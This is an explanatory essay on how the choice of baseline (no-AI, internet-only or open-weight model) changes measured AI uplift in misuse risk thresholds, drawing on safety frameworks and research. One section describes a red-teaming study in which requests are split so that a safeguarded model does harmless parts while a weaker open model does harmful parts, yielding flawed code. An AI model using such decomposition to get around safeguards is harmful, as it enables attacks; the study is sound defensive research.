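# Choosing the baseline for measuring AI uplift in misuse risk thresholds

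## Risk thresholds, uplift and the candidate baselines

A risk threshold for an AI model is a limit set in advance. If a model exceeds it, the developer has to add safeguards, withhold the model or stop building it. Many thresholds concern misuse, which is harm that people do on purpose with a model's help. The usual cases are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Most misuse thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much easier the model makes an attack than it would be in a baseline situation. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. The baseline may be a world without AI, a person with a search engine, or a person running the best AI model that anyone can download.

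### The Seoul commitments

Much of the present vocabulary comes from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to check whether its models had crossed the thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

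The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that a model may have a dangerous ability and still stay within the threshold, provided its safeguards work. The signatories left themselves free to base a threshold on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and they planned to work on proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in France. Neither document sets a numerical threshold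 or specifies a baseline for measuring the assistance.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave this definition to the 166 experts they surveyed and described a risk threshold as a threshold stated in terms of probability and severity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points.

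Companies more often write capability thresholds, which use something the model can do, such as guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure, as a stand-in for a level of risk. They do this because capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But capability is a rough stand-in for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that a novice's knowledge of a weapon might look tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials.

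Either kind of threshold can refer to the total risk or only to the part that a model adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the total "absolute risk" and the difference from a baseline "marginal risk". As an invented example, if the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack is 2% with a certain model on the market and 1.5% without it, the absolute risk is 2% and the marginal risk is half a percentage point. The risk would exceed an absolute limit of 1% even without the model, but the model would stay within a marginal limit of one percentage point.

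Misuse thresholds usually measure marginal risk because attackers have other tools available. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry on anthrax gives a would-be poisoner no new information. The Frontier Model Forum therefore limits company safety frameworks to cases where a model heightens risk and is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. Williams and colleagues also consider marginal risk generally easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophic attacks are rare and depend heavily on context.

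However, "marginal risk" can be measured against different baselines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose, so their baseline includes earlier AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the term for all the risk that AI adds compared with a situation in which attackers make no significant use of it. A model that only matches its predecessors has a marginal risk near zero under the first definition, even if the marginal risk of AI as a whole may be large under the second.

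### What an uplift threshold has to specify

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve, or in the chance that an attack succeeds, when a model joins a stated set of other resources. As a formula:

uplift = R(B + M) − R(B)

Here B is the set of resources under the baseline, M is the model, and R is the result, measured the same way both times. An uplift threshold is a limit on this difference. Whoever writes one has to decide what R measures, what B contains, and how large a difference is too large.

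R can be as narrow as a score on a written test or as broad as the harm society should expect in a year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the broad definition in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They then subtract the baseline figure from the figure with AI and add up the differences across attack types.

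In a hypothetical kind of fraud, criminals make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 5% of them, and each success causes a loss of $1 million. The expected annual loss is $10 million. With an AI model, they make 300 attempts and succeed in 8% of them, which raises the expected loss to $24 million. The uplift in expected harm is therefore $14 million a year. An experiment that compared only success rates would measure an increase of three percentage points and miss the 100 extra attempts.

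Uplift on one stage of an attack can also be very different from uplift on the whole attack. For an attack that must pass through several stages, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. If those probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If a model raises the second probability to 40%, the attack succeeds 2% of the time, so the uplift is 20 percentage points on that stage and one percentage point on the attack.

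The ratio, however, is two in both places. This is the main reason to be careful about the unit. A rise from 1% to 3% is two percentage points and a tripling, while a rise from 40% to 60% is twenty percentage points but only a factor of one and a half. A rule against rises of more than ten points would prohibit only the second, and a rule against doubling would prohibit only the first. If the number of attempts and the damage per success stay constant, the added expected harm is proportional to the difference in points. A ratio shows how much a model changes the prospects of an attack that was very hard to begin with, but it is undefined when nobody succeeds under the baseline, because the baseline rate is zero.

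Thresholds often specify no unit of uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework for setting a threshold of "material uplift" without giving a figure. Raman and colleagues are slightly more specific, using "substantial" to mean more than detectable. They warn against using statistical significance as the threshold, because a statistically significant effect can be small.

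A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertain estimates. Suppose the limit is ten percentage points and a study finds an uplift of six, with a confidence interval from one to thirteen. The model passes if the rule uses the average and fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend further study with a larger sample whenever the interval includes the threshold.

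### What an attacker has under each baseline

Under the no-AI baseline, attackers have books, human experts, laboratories and ordinary software, but no modern AI. Nobody can test volunteers in a world without modern AI, so analysts generally have to estimate this baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for a series of cyberattack scenarios, from phishing to espionage, then adjusts the figures to account for AI. Some researchers use the term "pre-AI" instead. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example, but ChatGPT was already available in 2023, so "pre-AI" does not strictly exclude modern AI.

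The internet-only baseline is a person with web search and public documents but no AI model. It is the usual control condition in an uplift trial, an experiment in which one group gets a model and another does not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a typical case from March 2026, in which novices with access to several leading models and novices restricted to ordinary internet search attempted the same biosecurity knowledge tasks. This baseline offers less than a no-AI world because the volunteer has no experienced colleague or laboratory unless the experimenters provide them, but it also offers more because today's web contains guides and code that AI helped to write.

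Under the open-model baseline, the attacker has all of that material and the most capable model whose weights are public. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A user who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what it does. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so at the frontier Tse and colleagues expect this risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

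The developer also cannot take an open-weight model back. A company that offers a closed model through its own servers can withdraw it quickly, because users never hold a copy. Open weights have "no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), because people can copy and share them indefinitely. If the developer deletes the original file, the copies remain, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. An open-weight model that has entered the baseline therefore stays there. Anterola and colleagues account for the manner of release with a multiplier on harm. They set it at one for a model offered publicly through a company's servers; it is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights.

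The open-model baseline is one kind of "post-AI" baseline, which is any comparison with AI systems already available. A competitor's closed model would be another, but unlike an open model, it can still be withdrawn or given tighter safeguards.

### One model, three results

Suppose testers give groups of 100 beginners a demanding planning exercise, and 45 people in the group with a new model complete it. All figures here are invented, and the no-AI figure is an analyst's estimate.

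| Baseline | Succeed under the baseline | Succeed with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 5 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 40 points | 9 |
| Internet-only | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Open-model | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0 points | 1 |

The uplift is large, moderate or nil depending on the baseline, though the model and the beginners' performance with it are the same in every row. A limit of 20 points stops the model only under the no-AI baseline. A limit of 10 points also stops it under the internet-only baseline, and no limit above zero stops it under the open-model baseline. The figures would differ for other attackers. For a team of trained specialists, the no-AI figure might already be 60, which leaves much less room for any model to improve their performance.

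### Dates, earlier models and human experts

Each of these baselines also needs a date. A frozen baseline consists of what was available at a fixed point in the past, such as the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which a developer fixes its standard in, for example, 2023 and never adjusts it. A moving baseline is whatever is available at the time of the test, so it rises as tools improve. "Internet search" can be either, depending on whether the author means the web as it was in a stated year or as it is when the volunteers use it.

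Some evaluators compare a new model with the same developer's previous one. Williams and colleagues cite as an example the British AI Safety Institute's 2024 tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 38 of the 100 beginners in the hypothetical case above had succeeded with the older model, the new one would add seven percentage points. Those seven points exclude whatever the older model had already contributed.

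A human expert baseline compares the model's score with an expert's on the same task. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons need more rigorous and more transparent human baselines to be meaningful. Because nobody in the comparison works with the model's help, it measures the model's ability but doesn't directly measure uplift. A model that matches a trained virologist could greatly improve a beginner's prospects while barely helping a laboratory that already employs ten virologists.

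## Arguments for and against each baseline

Two people could accept all three results of the hypothetical trial of 100 beginners and still disagree about releasing the model, because one might care about what this release would change and the other about how much danger AI as a whole has created.

### The substitution argument

The argument for the open-model baseline is that withholding a new model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally helpful one. They would use that model instead and be just as likely to succeed, while legitimate users would go without the new model. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for open-weight releases and say that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

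The same argument applies to safeguards. As Williams and colleagues describe the intuition, if a similarly capable model has no comparable protection, a company may wonder why it should spend time and money on protection that doesn't make the world appreciably safer. Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for their competitor clauses, which let them relax safeguards when another developer has released a similar model with weaker ones.

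*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss model, notes that a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are public. The researchers therefore gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies, and compared gpt-oss with other models that people could already use.

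But the same fact can also support more caution. Users go on modifying open weights for years, so two models that score the same on release day may be unequal a year later. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm the release could eventually cause. They cite DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. If a model like this remains vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and retraining can weaken the safeguards further.

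### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Much of the debate about marginal risk draws on Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that others build on, and an open one has widely available weights. They adapted a method from computer security, called threat modelling, into six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time:

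1. Identify the threat, including how the misuse would happen, who would attempt it and what resources they would have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, which is what open models add given those risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new defences that use AI.
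6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached different conclusions. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails, and free penetration-testing kits such as Metasploit. Defenders had the same tools and paid outsiders to report bugs. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this search with open models, and they considered the marginal risk low. Under the sixth step, they listed two assumptions behind this judgement: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. If either assumption fails, the risk has to be reassessed.

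The second case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Here too, people already had many substitutes. They had used Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still found that open image models had added to the harm, because people could retrain a model to depict a specific person and share it with others who had no expertise. So a new tool that requires much less skill still adds marginal risk, even if an older tool can do the same job.

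The second and third steps specify a world "absent open foundation models", which still has web search and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues also allow "other relevant reference points", including hypothetical ones, such as the same model released through a company's servers. An analyst may therefore compare a new open model with the best existing open model, but the framework doesn't require it. Anyone who cites the framework to argue that a new open model is harmless because an equal one is already public has changed the baseline in steps two and three, usually to a more lenient one.

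Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to review earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. They considered the studies insufficient on their own to show that open models increased the risk to society, but did not call them flawed. This lack of evidence does not favor the view that the risk is low over the view that it is high.

### Three conditions for substitution

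When an equally capable model is already available, a developer's own model adds no risk only if attackers would otherwise use the other one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match those on a competitor's equally capable model. The same conditions apply to a developer who justifies releasing a model by pointing out that people can already download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues base their ratings of these conditions on judgement rather than measurement, and they don't present the list as complete.

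The substitution argument assumes that attackers know about the other model, which Williams and colleagues rate as questionable. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may choose a famous model over a more capable one. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, the attacker's chances improve even though a better tool was already available. A defender of the argument can reply that a determined attacker will look for the best tool, and that developers advertise how capable their open models are. This reply is more convincing for organised groups than for isolated beginners, but many biological thresholds concern beginners.

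**Attackers can switch easily.** Williams and colleagues expect switching to be easy in most cases but rate this condition as questionable too, since moving from a closed model to an open one may require computing power and technical work. Cloud companies and model-hosting services make the move easier by running open models for their customers. But a hosting service can see which models its customers are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with it. An attacker who wants to avoid all monitoring has to run the model on private hardware, which costs more.

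**Attackers gain nothing by combining models.** Williams and colleagues consider this condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may achieve more together than any of them could alone. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

Jones and colleagues observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult but innocent part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model with good safeguards will do the first part and refuse the second. A weaker open model will attempt both but lacks the skill for the first. In their experiment, they gave each part to the model suited to it. One test aimed to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of programming task and flaw. They also ran each model alone, both with a single request and with the task split into parts, to make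 sure that any gain came from combining models and not just from dividing the work.

The table gives the results with Claude 3 Opus, which was Anthropic's strongest model at the time. For each weaker model alone, the table shows the better of its two results. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded 0% of the time.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
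| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

The attacker never had to bypass Claude's safeguards, because every request to Claude was harmless. Jones and colleagues found similar jumps for hacking scripts, manipulative social media posts and explicit images. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because another AI model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus had helped to write the test questions. The researchers think that a stricter test would still show large gaps.

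Uplift is what a new model adds to the baseline resources, so a comparison against an open-model baseline should give one group both models. Here, adding Claude 3 Opus to Llama 2 70B raised the success rate by 39 points. Testing the models separately could miss this uplift, because Claude alone had a success rate of 0% and Llama alone about 3%.

A better baseline model can even increase the uplift. Claude 3 Opus added 4 points when the public model was Llama 2 13B but 39 when it was the more capable 70B version, because the smaller model mostly could not use Claude's help. Jones and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, since someone else's later release may create new ways to misuse it.

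The experiment by Jones and colleagues is stronger evidence against the substitution argument when the new model is more skilled than the public ones than when they are equal. The gains came from pairing a skilled model that refused with a less skilled one that complied. A public model that was as skilled as the new one and refused nothing could do both parts itself. Combining the two might still help if they had the same overall score but were good at different things, which Jones and colleagues did not set out to measure.

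### Total risk and the no-AI baseline

The main argument for the no-AI baseline is that potential victims face the combined risk from every available model, regardless of which one an attacker chooses. The substitution argument, by contrast, concerns one developer's decision.

Assessing each model's marginal risk can miss the combined risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI and 3% if attackers have model A, model B or both. Once either model is available, the other adds nothing, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the two models together have raised the risk by two percentage points. A comparison with a no-AI world captures that increase. It also captures the gradual build-up that *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about, in which each new model looks safe compared with the last.

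For a danger that exists only because of AI, the no-AI baseline is zero, so the marginal and absolute risks are the same. Koessler and colleagues give the example of AI systems going rogue. For existing threats that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, they think thresholds should usually limit the increase in risk.

The obvious objection to the no-AI baseline is that it attributes existing risk to a new release. If a third developer releases model C, which is no better than A or B, this baseline attributes two percentage points of risk to C. But the chance of an attack would still be 3% if the developer withheld C. A rule that blocked C would burden its developer and users without making anyone safer, at least if the conditions for substitution held.

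The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* raises related objections to standards fixed at a past date. Careful developers could fall behind if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a single company may be unable to maintain such a standard unless the whole industry or several governments adopt it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment may make an attack easier even if no one uses a model.

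This last objection applies more to a frozen baseline than to a no-AI one. An analyst can try to estimate what today's world would be like without AI but with current equipment and prices. That is harder than using historical figures, because AI has already influenced the software and documents people use, but it avoids attributing the cheaper equipment to AI. The worry about careful developers falling behind is a reason to apply the same standard to all developers. It doesn't show that the no-AI comparison overstates the risk.

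A threshold can establish that AI has made an attack too likely without making the latest developer solely responsible for solving the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They might do so through safeguards on many models or defences outside AI. However, a company's safety framework binds only that company, so a no-AI threshold in it can stop one release but can't make anyone else act.

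### Beginners, experts and internet search

A search engine is a beginner's most obvious alternative to an AI model, so the internet-only baseline measures what a model adds beyond what web search already provides. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biosecurity. One group of researchers found that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but another pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Kapoor and colleagues called an MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it did not compare open models with closed models or web search.

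The baseline also fits the wording of some thresholds. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as concerning "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" who want to create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those novices could have done otherwise.

A web-search baseline can overstate how much a model helps experts. A trained virologist also has textbooks, journal subscriptions, specialist software and colleagues to consult. Restricting the virologist to web search removes resources that a real attacker with the same training would use, so the measured uplift may include help those resources would have provided. Suppose that specialists complete a task 40% of the time with web search and 60% with web search and a model, an apparent uplift of 20 points. If they complete it 60% of the time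 with their usual resources and 65% when they add the model, the relevant uplift is five points.

An internet-only baseline can also understate uplift. A model that operates laboratory software may greatly help a team that owns the software but be of little use to someone with only a browser. If the specialists' success rate rose from 60% to 90% when they added the model to their usual resources, the internet-only trial would have understated their uplift by ten points. Evaluators therefore have to specify the attacker and the attacker's resources, which is the first step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, before they choose a baseline. In the framework's cybersecurity case, sophisticated attackers already had automated tools, so a comparison with web search alone would have applied only to the least equipped attackers.

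Even for beginners, the internet-only baseline comes closer to measuring what AI as a whole adds than what would change if a developer withheld one model, because outside the trial the control group could use a different chatbot. The objection about blaming one release for existing risk therefore applies here too. The internet-only baseline's practical advantage over the no-AI baseline is that researchers can observe the control group instead of estimating how it would have performed.

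### Other developers' recklessness

Some people object to marginal reasoning on moral grounds. They argue that a developer who helps make an attack possible has done something wrong even if another developer would have helped just as much. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

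The aviation comparison has a weakness. Each unsafe airline endangers its own passengers, so a second one clearly adds deaths, but an attacker may need only one AI model, in which case a second might add very little risk. Williams and colleagues mention a closer parallel in biology, where people sometimes consider the added risk from one more laboratory working with a virus to be relatively low when several already do. They note, however, that those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight, unlike frontier AI developers.

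Their asbestos example covers the case where no single contributor makes a difference. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill without its contribution. Under the usual "but-for" test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, so none of the five companies would be liable. Courts in some jurisdictions would set that test aside for this reason and hold all five liable. The earlier example of models A and B has the same structure.

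A developer might answer that a safeguard is pointless if it prevents no harm, but this assumes that other developers' behaviour is fixed. Koessler and colleagues say that if companies also counted the systems they *expect* competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it predicted that the others would. Such predictions would then be partly self-fulfilling. They also ask whether the baseline should include a company's own existing systems. If it does, a company that released a dangerous model last year can cite that model this year to argue that its next one adds little risk.

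The moral objection is therefore more persuasive against some comparators than others. Developers cannot remove an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, even if they all agree to, so it is accurate to include that model in the baseline. The objection is stronger against including a competitor's closed model, because its owner can still withdraw it. A model that nobody has released yet should be the hardest to use as an excuse, since everyone involved still has a choice.

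### The rail safety principle

Marginal comparisons have a long history in transport. Under the European rail principle GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions GAMAB as a precedent for marginal risk in AI. The paper adds that mature safety-critical industries mostly judge systems against set criteria and a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use several different baselines.

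French law applies a version of the principle to metros, trams and similar systems. A 2017 decree requires a new system's overall safety to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems, taking account of improvements in good practice and of operating experience. In *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to demonstrate this.

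The guide allows the comparison only if the reference system has a good operating record and the state's inspectors have accepted it. The applicant must understand the reference system's limits and conditions of use, and identify every difference between it and the new system. If no suitable reference exists, as with a new kind of design, the applicant must analyse the risks directly and show that the new system meets a safety objective set in advance. The applicant also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians.

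One of STRMTG's exclusions is especially relevant to the substitution argument. A new tram line may attract people who would otherwise have travelled by road, which is more dangerous. A purely marginal calculation would count their increased safety as a benefit. STRMTG doesn't allow this because, it argues, doing so would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. An operator could otherwise justify a fairly dangerous tram by pointing out that cars are worse.

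"At least as safe as the existing system" guarantees acceptable safety only if the existing system is acceptably safe. French regulators ensure this through the operating record and the inspectors' approval. The usual post-AI baseline has no such check. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines this baseline as including the most risk-enabling models already available, so a new model is compared with the most dangerous one that attackers can get. If that model makes a biological attack intolerably likely, a new model that is "no worse" may do so too.

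If the French form of the rail principle were applied to AI, a developer could compare a new model only with one that a regulator had already accepted as safe. A model without effective safeguards would not become a valid baseline just because anyone can download it.

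## Baselines in researchers' threshold proposals

In February 2025, Raman and four colleagues at the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended thresholds for eight kinds of AI risk. They cite Kapoor and colleagues' method of comparing a model with existing threats and defences, but add that unmitigated risk in a field is not a sufficient reason to take similar risks with AI. Their view of existing dangers is close to that of the French rail authority.

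### The Berkeley weapons threshold

A model crosses the Berkeley threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to malicious users than baseline sources, which Raman and colleagues list as internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. The comparison covers information, planning and help with carrying out an attack.

The list contains no AI model, so the baseline is close to internet-only, though some manuals and journals may not be available through a web search. The wording gives no date, so "internet archives" could mean the web of February 2025 or the web on the day of the test.

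Raman and colleagues distinguish three sizes of increase. A detectable increase is one that a sensitive evaluation can pick up, such as a 10% rise in the accuracy of attack plans with no other change. They say the developer should treat this as a warning, look harder for other dangerous abilities and invest in safeguards. They would not call it intolerable, partly because that would give developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests. They set the threshold at a substantial increase, which is larger. A severe increase would bring a non-expert up to expert level. Acting at "substantial" leaves a margin of safety in case the tests have underestimated the model.

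The two higher levels roughly match lines that Anthropic had drawn for its own tests. The yellow line was a 25-percentage-point rise in accuracy, and the red line was a non-expert reaching expert level. Anthropic described the red line as a "substantial lowering of barriers", so it uses "substantial" for a more dangerous model than Berkeley does.

Raman and colleagues also say that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can bypass almost all of them with jailbreaks or remove them by retraining. They want testers to have versions of the model that need no jailbreaking. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a dangerous model can stay within a threshold if its safeguards work.

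### Three numerical tests

The Berkeley paper offers three ways to decide whether an increase is substantial. A model presents an intolerable risk if it meets any applicable test at any relevant stage of an attack:

- The attacker's probability of success rises by at least 25 percentage points.
- The accuracy, completeness or similar quality of the attack plan rises by at least 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
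- On other measures that allow a comparison with experts, the model takes non-experts at least halfway from their baseline to expert level, and the rise is at least 10 points.

In a hypothetical trial of one stage of an attack, one group of novices has web search, and another has both web search and a new model. Specialists score the accuracy of each plan the novices write and estimate its chance of success. The novices also take a troubleshooting test, on which trained specialists average 60 out of 100.

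| Measure | Web search | Web search and model | Rise | Rise needed to cross | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 25 points | Not crossed |
| Plan accuracy | 40 | 58 | 18 points | 25 points | Not crossed |
| Troubleshooting test | 30 | 48 | 18 points | 15 points | Crossed |

The model crosses the threshold only on the troubleshooting test, so it would have stayed below the threshold if the evaluators had left that test out. With small groups, the two "not crossed" results might also be too uncertain to rely on.

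The halfway test also depends on which experts set the top of the scale. If the specialists averaged 90 instead of 60, the halfway point would be 60, and a score of 48 would fall well short. A stronger panel therefore makes the test more lenient, because more uplift is needed to cross the threshold. If the specialists averaged only 40, the halfway point would be 35, but the ten-point minimum would raise the requirement to 40.

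An attack with several stages can become much more likely to succeed even if the increase at each stage stays under a limit of 25 points. If an attack has three stages and novices have a 20% chance of completing each, they complete the whole attack 0.8% of the time. A model that raises each chance to 40% stays under the limit at every stage, but the chance of completing the attack rises eightfold, to 6.4%. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.08 to 0.64. Raman and colleagues do not tie the 25 points to an expected number of attacks or deaths, and they call their recommended levels provisional.

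### Trained attackers and other models

Raman and colleagues consider web search a suitable baseline for attackers with little technical training, who are relatively numerous. For highly trained attackers, they suggest also comparing the model with specialist textbooks and with technical documents that are not on the open internet. Evaluators could also test whether the model makes biological design software or automated laboratory equipment easier to use. This matters most for the weapons with the worst consequences, such as a new or enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

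The numerical tests fit these attackers less well. Experts start at or near the top of the novice-to-expert scale, so evaluators learn little about them from the halfway test. A team that would succeed 80% of the time without the model cannot gain 25 points. The model might still help that team make a deadlier weapon, but evaluators would miss this if they measured only the chance of success.

Raman and colleagues say that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful but should never be the only comparison. They argue that AI risk could grow exponentially if each new model only had to resemble existing ones. They object most firmly to a developer justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They also object to using every available model as a reference, because models without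 adequate safeguards are already widely available.

In the invented trial, novices with the best existing open model might already score 45 on the troubleshooting test, so the new model would add only three points to what attackers can do. The developer could report that figure, but the 18-point rise over web search would still count. The Berkeley paper sets no separate limit for comparisons with other models, so the result depends on the comparison with non-AI sources.

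### The Berkeley cyber thresholds

The Berkeley thresholds for cyberattacks have no equivalent list of baseline sources. One threshold covers models with enough expertise to assist in new or highly sophisticated attacks. Others cover models that change attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or that make attacks practical against previously unaffected targets. These last two are relative to the current state of attack and defence, so their baseline moves whenever either improves.

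A year later, members of the same centre published *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which found that company thresholds typically lacked specifics about who would attack and how. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, and illustrate the method with phishing. They want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one, but they do not propose a single definitive threshold. Their method leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, who has to decide which AI tools the attackers in the comparison already have.

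### Defining the baseline before the test

Koessler and colleagues do not choose a baseline for existing threats such as cyberattacks. They say the relevant baseline is often unclear, since it might or might not include current AI systems, and that whoever sets a threshold must clearly define its baseline.

They do specify that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms, not as a percentage of the starting level. Their example is that a 5% rise matters far more for heart-attack deaths than for shark-attack deaths. In an imaginary country with 100,000 heart-attack deaths and 20 shark-attack deaths a year, a 5% rise would add 5,000 heart-attack deaths but only one shark-attack death. The Berkeley limits are also absolute, since they count percentage points.

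Koessler and colleagues also say that, for threats that exist without AI, the baseline risk has to be estimated before the threshold is set, and the threshold has to be set before anyone estimates how much a particular model adds. They favor thresholds partly because thresholds discourage people from deciding what risk is acceptable after they know what they want to do. But they also warn that a threshold gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. A company free to pick the baseline after the trial could do this without altering any data. In the earlier example of 100 beginners, the model added 40 points, 15 points or nothing, depending on the comparison.

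They also say that a threshold should at least require the model to be a cause of the harm, and they suggest the but-for test as a way to establish this. Taken literally, the test favours a baseline that includes other AI models, because if an attacker would have switched to another model and succeeded anyway, the harm would have happened without the model under review. A regulator who wanted a no-AI baseline would have to say that "without the model" means without any comparable AI.

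In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline was pre-AI or post-AI. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare for the combined risk from many models.

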